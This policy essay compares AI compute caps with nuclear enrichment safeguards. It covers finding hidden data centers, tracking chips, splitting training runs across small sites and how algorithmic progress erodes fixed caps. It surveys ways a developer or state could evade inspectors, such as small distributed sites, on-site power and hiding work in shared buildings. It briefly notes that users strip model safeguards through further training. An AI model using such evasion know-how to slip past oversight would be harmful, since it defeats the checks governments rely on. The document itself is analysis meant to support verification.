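Estimates of the floor area a data center needs are rough. The 100 MW Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates covers 100,000 m², while *How to Catch a GPU* assumes that a 10 MW site would fit in 2,000 m², a fifth of the area per megawatt. Tightly packed AI chips take up less space but need as much cooling, so a small site has an unusual amount of cooling for its size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Below about 5 MW, cooling towers aren't economical, and a site can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 0.1 MW site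 fits in a 12-meter container.

The 10 MW limit comes from one experiment by Joshua Clymer, described in *How to Catch a GPU*. His image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence of where the limit lies, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than one researcher with public images.

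Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes such images as poorly suited to finding sites from scratch. Its examples start with company announcements and use images to correct them. The builder of the Ajman site announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the local utility's annotated images and the size of a third substation allowed a good estimate of the site's power supply. An estimate based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

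Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* is more optimistic, and says that cooling equipment makes large data centers discoverable. The two views are compatible if analysts have another reason to look in a particular place, such as the presence of power lines. Scher and colleagues point out that public satellite images already show the lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as large data centers. They add that governments can share electricity records more easily than other intelligence, because the records reveal less.

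If inspectors only had to check sites above 10 MW, the list would be manageable. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, though this probably misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. Inspectors would also have to consider cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137, as well as smelters, chip factories and paper mills. They could visit all of these within a year or two. If the threshold were 0.1 MW, millions of American businesses would be candidates for inspection.

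Construction also gives warning of an undeclared data center. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and changes on a building site are easy to see from above. A developer can shorten that time by converting an existing building. xAI put Colossus 1 into an empty factory and had it running in about four months.

By these measures, AI is much easier to police than enrichment. The 23 MW site of B200s that could perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year draws roughly 300 times as much power as a centrifuge plant that could make one significant quantity in that time.

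### Chips that nobody has located

The supply chain also makes limits on AI easier to verify. Iran makes its own centrifuges in workshops, but no country can secretly make frontier AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print their finest features. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, to find the chips that developers had bought before the agreement.

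That search would start with incomplete records. Epoch AI had, by its own count, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. The authors expect that analysts could trace most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced. If each needed as much power as an H100, a million chips would draw about 1,500 MW, as much as roughly 150 hidden sites of 10 MW each.

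*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking beyond chips to other specialized data center components, since their suppliers also keep records. This is similar to the JCPOA's monitoring of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, but the data center suppliers are mostly private companies with many ordinary customers.

### One run at many sites

A developer could avoid building anything large by dividing a training run among several small sites. Each site trains on a different part of the data, and the sites combine their results. This used to be impractical because internet connections are much slower than the links between chips in one building. Newer methods let each site train alone and exchange updates only occasionally. The newsletter *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a DeepMind method that makes distributed training about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient.

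If splitting the work among buildings required no extra computing, three buildings of about 8 MW each, filled with B200s, could perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year. All three would be smaller than the sites that Clymer's classifier recognized. If splitting doubled the computing needed, the developer would need five or six buildings.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the best-known proposal against splitting, an amendment to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under the draft's original limit of 16 H100s per unmonitored group, an evader could have spread thousands of chips over groups just below that size and, if inspectors found one, denied that it was part of anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit of 1,280 GB of fast memory per group, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI estimates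 that this would nearly double an evader's cost for a secret run at the scale of leading models and require five times as many sites.

These figures compare splitting under the new rule with splitting under the old one. They do not compare splitting with training at one site, which is the comparison a negotiator would most want. They also come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

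MIRI considers a training run spread across small undeclared sites very unlikely to stay secret, because it would involve tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. This argument is convincing for the largest runs, but it does not apply to a run just above the draft treaty's ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Three groups of 16 H100s could finish such a run in about a year if slow links between them caused no delay, and three sites would need only a few trusted people.

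### Private power and mixed buildings

A developer who generated electricity on site would not appear in a utility's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than that, so a government might be able to power a large site covertly. But for most developers, the generators would reveal the site. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus 1 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. Diesel generators for a 10 MW site would burn roughly two tanker trucks of fuel a day.

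A site also has to shed the same heat wherever its electricity comes from. If a state put the site underground, satellites might not distinguish it from other tunnels, as at Isfahan. Seismic sensors can detect the vibration of cooling machinery, but only from nearby, and *How to Catch a GPU* warns that damping could defeat them.

Hiding AI work inside a known data center would often be simpler than hiding the data center itself. Outsiders can learn a lot about a building without learning what its computers are doing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska site has 237 MW of IT power and lists four types of chip there, but marks the site's likely user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a site might not reveal who uses it.

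The IAEA checks buildings against their plans, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes the same check for data centers, to make sure that they have no hidden rooms full of chips. This check would not catch a developer who ran a forbidden job on chips that inspectors had already counted.

### How much doubt to accept

No search can establish that a country has no hidden data centers. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, compares the problem with the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they did not set either number. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty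 that followed left out underground tests.

Daley argues that such doubts reinforce each other in AI. To learn whether a run stayed under a limit, inspectors need data about chips, networks and workloads, but the same data also reveal how a laboratory works and how fast a country could mobilize its computing. The inspected country therefore restricts the data. Opponents of the agreement then cite the remaining uncertainty and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analytical tools can speed up this cycle, because inspectors can use them to extract more secrets from the same records.

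Iran's quarrel with the IAEA supports part of this. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran says the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi had to promise to protect confidential information. But the working relationship between Iran and the IAEA broke down mainly because of years of noncompliance and then a war. Inspectors had worked in the centrifuge halls for decades without the cycle ending in collapse.

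The argument also applies unevenly to data centers. Searches for large hidden sites rely on satellites, power lines and chip sales, and don't require looking inside a laboratory. The cycle that Daley describes begins when inspectors must tell one job from another in a shared building, or add up a run that several companies have divided among themselves, which he calls an accounting problem rather than a detection problem. A power limit on whole sites mostly avoids the need to tell jobs apart, but not the need to add up divided runs.

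Daley himself considers it defensible to monitor large training runs for now. He asks how large an undeclared run the parties must be able to detect, how soon and with what probability. Current methods suggest a partial answer. Governments could expect to find a single new 100 MW site before it opened, and probably a 10 MW site once they had reason to look at the area. They could not expect to find a 1 MW site of B200s, which would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 17 days. An agreement with a limit that low would have to rely on tracking chips, because searching for buildings would take too long.

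## Why a fixed amount of computing is not a fixed amount of danger

Even if inspectors could find every data center and count every chip, a limit on power would work only if a given amount of computing led to a given level of danger. Enrichment meets the equivalent condition. Making one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU at 0.3% tails. Better centrifuges finish that work sooner, but no invention can reduce the amount required.

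AI has no equivalent figure. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, so the FLOP needed for a dangerous model falls while a negotiated cap stays fixed. The cap could become useless within a few years or work for decades, depending on how fast that requirement falls, and estimates of the rate vary widely.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better model designs, training methods or data let developers do more with the same computing. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They fitted an equation that relates a model's errors to its size and amount of training data, and that lets both count for more each year. They estimated that the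 computing needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about three a year. Their 95% confidence interval corresponds to a factor between 1.8 and 6.3 a year.

Their data covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind later used a wider measure of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then split each score into a part due to computing and a part due to everything else:

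capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The value of k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

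That result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a factor of 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at MIRI, estimates how fast the computing needed to match an existing AI result falls. It tracks the least computing any model had used to reach each of 13 capability levels on a public index. That minimum fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a factor of 57 in a weighted average.

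Estimates for the individual levels ranged from a factor of two to nearly 30,000, which a commenter on the post took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers trained them with the tests in mind. Even so, the commenter expected the computing needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall about thirteenfold within a year.

| Source | Yearly fall in computing needed | Range | What it covers |
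|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.8–6.3 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1–50 | Leading models on many tests |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10 times | 2–50 | All training, as a personal best guess |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2–200 | Catching up with existing models |

Two other estimates are close to the lowest figure in this table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the figure at about four times a year in 2025, and a study of AI prices that put it at about three.

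The rates for leading models apply to a capability that nobody has reached yet. Once one developer reaches it, the faster catch-up rate determines how soon others can follow. Followers know that the result is possible, and they can train on text from the stronger model.

### Ten years under a constant cap

The next table extends the earlier projection for a 100 MW cap by adding the lowest and middle published estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Performance per watt still improves by 1.25 times a year. "Effective computing" is the amount of computing that would be needed to get the same result with the first year's algorithms.

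| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effective computing after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Power that matches the original site after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 times | 3.1 times | 9.3 times | 11 MW |
| 3 times | 3.75 times | 740 times | 550,000 times | 180 W |
| 6 times | 7.5 times | 24,000 times | 560 million times | 0.2 W |

A cap would weaken long before the tenth year. Negotiators who wanted to delay a model as capable as those from the largest runs of 2025 by one year could choose a 23 MW cap on B200s. One year later, the same cap would delay that model by a little over three months at the low figure and seven weeks at the middle one. After two years, the delays would be 26 days and less than a week. To keep the delay at one year, regulators would have to cut the cap every year by 73% at the low figure or 87% at the middle one. A 20% annual cut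 would offset only the improvement in chips.

The ten-year figures are almost certainly too high. If algorithms improved sixfold every year for a decade, a single H100 could reproduce the largest training run of 2025 in about three hours. Ho and colleagues warned against this kind of projection in 2024. Their trend implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they found no gain that large in their data. They saw no compelling evidence that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one.

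Capability also grows much more slowly than effective computing. In the formula above, each doubling of effective computing adds the same amount to a model's score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the scores of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training computing stopped growing, better algorithms and data would still add about 0.3 a year (range 0.1 to 0.5).

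Under a constant power cap, better chips would add another 0.04. Leading models would then improve at about 60% of their recent pace, so ten years under the cap would bring about six years' worth of progress, a delay of about four years. At the ends of the range, those ten years would bring between two and a half and nearly ten years' worth, so the cap might delay progress by more than seven years or by almost nothing. These estimates assume that algorithms would improve as fast under a cap as they did without one.

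### Whether the trend would survive a cap

Every estimate above comes from years in which developers were also using far more computing each year, and the two trends may not be independent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of recent years. Together, those innovations cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier trend implied.

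Gundlach and colleagues then compared an LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind most current language models, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, this growing advantage and a better balance between model size and data explain 88% of the gain that the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

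If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like new ideas was developers scaling up a few old ones. They estimate that at small scales, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over roughly a decade, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware. They conclude that limits on computing, including those set by regulators, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

This is the best evidence that a cap would hold longer than the table suggests, but it depends on extrapolating from experiments of up to only about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to more than 10<sup>22</sup>. The experiments also leave out better data and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Even Gundlach and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of about 2.1 times a year. Combined with better chips, that would multiply effective computing under a constant cap by about 15,500 in ten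 years.

A cap at today's scale would also leave developers the advantages that transformers already have at that scale, and would only stop those advantages from growing. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in the computing used for training, and suspects that better data was the reason. A cap would give companies more reason to spend on data.

Some of the gains from data depend on larger models, however. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of the training computing, but Google had to train BERT first. If a cap prevented larger models, distillation would help other developers match the best existing model but would help them much less to surpass it.

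### Research on small machines

A power cap on data centers would not stop research on algorithms. A researcher with one H100 could repeat the largest experiment by Gundlach and colleagues in under an hour. Enrichment research can also continue on a small scale, so the JCPOA limited Iran to gas centrifuges for ten years. But a better enrichment method could at most make separative work cheaper or easier to hide, while a better training algorithm reduces the amount of computing needed to reach a given capability.

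Defenders of limits can reply that small experiments do not show which ideas will matter. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could perform worse than existing methods at small scale but better at large scale, so researchers without large computers might never discover it. The transformer is a weak example, because it was already nearly eight times as efficient as the LSTM in their smallest comparison. A cap would probably delay the large tests that confirm good ideas more than it would keep researchers from finding those ideas.

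### Copies

Every additional bomb requires more enriched uranium and more separative work. Training an AI model may take 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but making another copy of it requires only a file transfer.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, treats the ease with which AI models spread as one of the main failures of the nuclear analogy. Other governments can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, but very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training, and in 2024 many models only one generation behind the best were free to download. Theft would have the same effect as a release. The defense analyst Paul Scharre told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, "All it takes is one person to leak the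 model."

Because AI models can be copied, each inspection failure can do more harm. If the IAEA misses the diversion of one significant quantity of uranium, the state gains enough material for roughly one bomb, whereas the model from a single undetected forbidden training run may end up with any number of people.

Supporters of a power cap can reply that copying makes it more important to act before training, when there is no model to copy. Klyman and Piliero partly agree, since they regard computing as the part of AI that governments can control. Running copies also takes chips, so a power cap would limit how many copies a thief could use at once. It would not help if a single copy were dangerous.

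### No counterpart to 90%

Uranium has agreed markers, such as the 20% and 90% enrichment levels and the significant quantity. Klyman and Piliero add that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors have fairly clear limits to monitor. By contrast, an AI system that helps chemists design drugs may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and no setting or measurement separates the two uses.

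Kamel (2024) applies this to limits on computing in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, writing that a significant quantity of computing "will always be a moving target" because it depends on improvements in algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after a little over four years. At six times a year, the same reduction would take about two and a half years.

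The thresholds used for uranium are also partly conventions. The significant quantity is approximate, and the JCPOA's 3.67% limit has no special meaning in physics. Governments could likewise agree on a FLOP limit without proving that danger begins there, but they would need to revise it regularly, whereas a convention about uranium remains reasonable for decades. The JCPOA fixed the number of centrifuges for ten years, but in the three years after that, Iran's long-term plan would have adjusted the number to the machines' measured output.

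### Capability by degrees

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the value of nuclear weapons is nearly binary, because even one crude bomb changes a state's position in world politics. They compare AI with engines and electricity, which become more valuable as they improve.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* scores GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, with no obvious point at which a model becomes dangerous. Its scale may be the nearest thing AI has to an enrichment level, but the paper states that it is unclear what a score of 3 would mean. A single number also hides differences between models, since one may be strong at coding but weak at interpreting images.

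Because the value of computing rises gradually, a cap is harder to justify at any particular level, but even a partial delay is worth something. A developer held slightly below its goal has a slightly weaker model, whereas a state that has produced 20 kg of the 25 kg it needs has no bomb. But a developer that exceeded the cap by 10% would also get a somewhat better model, so the parties would be constantly tempted to cheat a little.

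Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might have a binary value if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Many supporters of limits on computing worry about this case, so the dispute over the nuclear comparison is largely about whether superintelligence is likely.

### Civil use

A centrifuge plant has few customers outside the nuclear industry, and Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI chips serve almost every industry. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. A limit on AI would therefore have far more opponents than a limit on enrichment, and many more businesses would have reason to look for ways around it.

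The chips in question are a very small share of all chips, so rules on large data centers need not affect phones or laptops. Governments could also regulate how companies divide their computing, as the AI Futures Project proposes, and leave most of it for customers. These points support a rule on chips or allocation more than a power cap, which would restrict both customer use and training.

### The critics' wider case

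Horowitz and Kahn think these differences make the whole nuclear framework unsuitable. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, and argue in AI Frontiers that a cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition. Horowitz and Kahn accept that chips are the closest equivalent, because one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced ones, but they expect this concentration to be temporary. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, and export controls give Chinese firms a strong reason to develop substitutes.

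Better algorithms weaken the cartel further. If freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have less need for restricted chips, and controlling those chips prevents less harm. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical work. They prefer bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

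Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that everyone understands how nuclear weapons could destroy the world, but nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could do so. States acted together on nuclear threats once they agreed that a threat was real and what it consisted of, and he thinks AI would need the same agreement first. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, which summarizes a similar critique, adds that software is harder to safeguard than nuclear material because it is intangible. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, warn that comparing AI with nuclear weapons as a threat to human existence distorts the debate about regulation.

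Klyman and Piliero propose limiting behavior, as a Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea does by restricting dangerous maneuvers without limiting the ships themselves. They argue that such agreements last longer because their terms do not depend on the technology. For AI, they suggest advance notice of large training runs and a pledge to limit its use in influence operations. Better algorithms would weaken a power cap but not a rule against influence operations, though that rule would restrain only those who chose to obey it.

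### What a cap could still do

Horowitz and Kahn's point about enriched uranium is weaker than it looks. Enriched uranium is hard to get because states have controlled centrifuges, not because the mineral is scarce. Many countries mine natural uranium, and anyone with centrifuges can enrich it. The Iranian and North Korean programs show that these controls have been imperfect. Controls on enrichment have mostly gained governments time, and Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls on chips can do that too. They ask what governments would do with the time.

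Defenders of a cap would answer that the delay is valuable because it gives researchers time to make AI systems safer and governments time to agree on rules. They can also cite evidence that computing has contributed more to progress than algorithms have. Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in language models since 2014 to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better algorithms. A cap that stopped models and data from growing would slow progress even if algorithms kept improving.

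Stewart's condition may also be easier to meet than it sounds. He is writing about a global agency, but the JCPOA needed the agreement of only seven countries and the European Union. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing for advanced AI, according to Klyman and Piliero, so those two governments could begin. Kamel would add a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries that accept limits on computing would share in the benefits of AI.

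The case for delay is weakest if AI systems learn to do AI research themselves. Each improvement in algorithms would then produce better or more numerous automated researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. Economists model this with a number called the return on research effort. If it is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any new chips, and a power cap would fail quickly. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI notes that many of them start from rates of progress that are probably too low, so acceleration is more likely than they suggest. It also notes that they ignore the possibility that the largest gains need ever larger training runs, which would make acceleration less likely. Automated researchers would run on chips, so a cap on all AI computing would slow them somewhat, but a cap on training alone would not.
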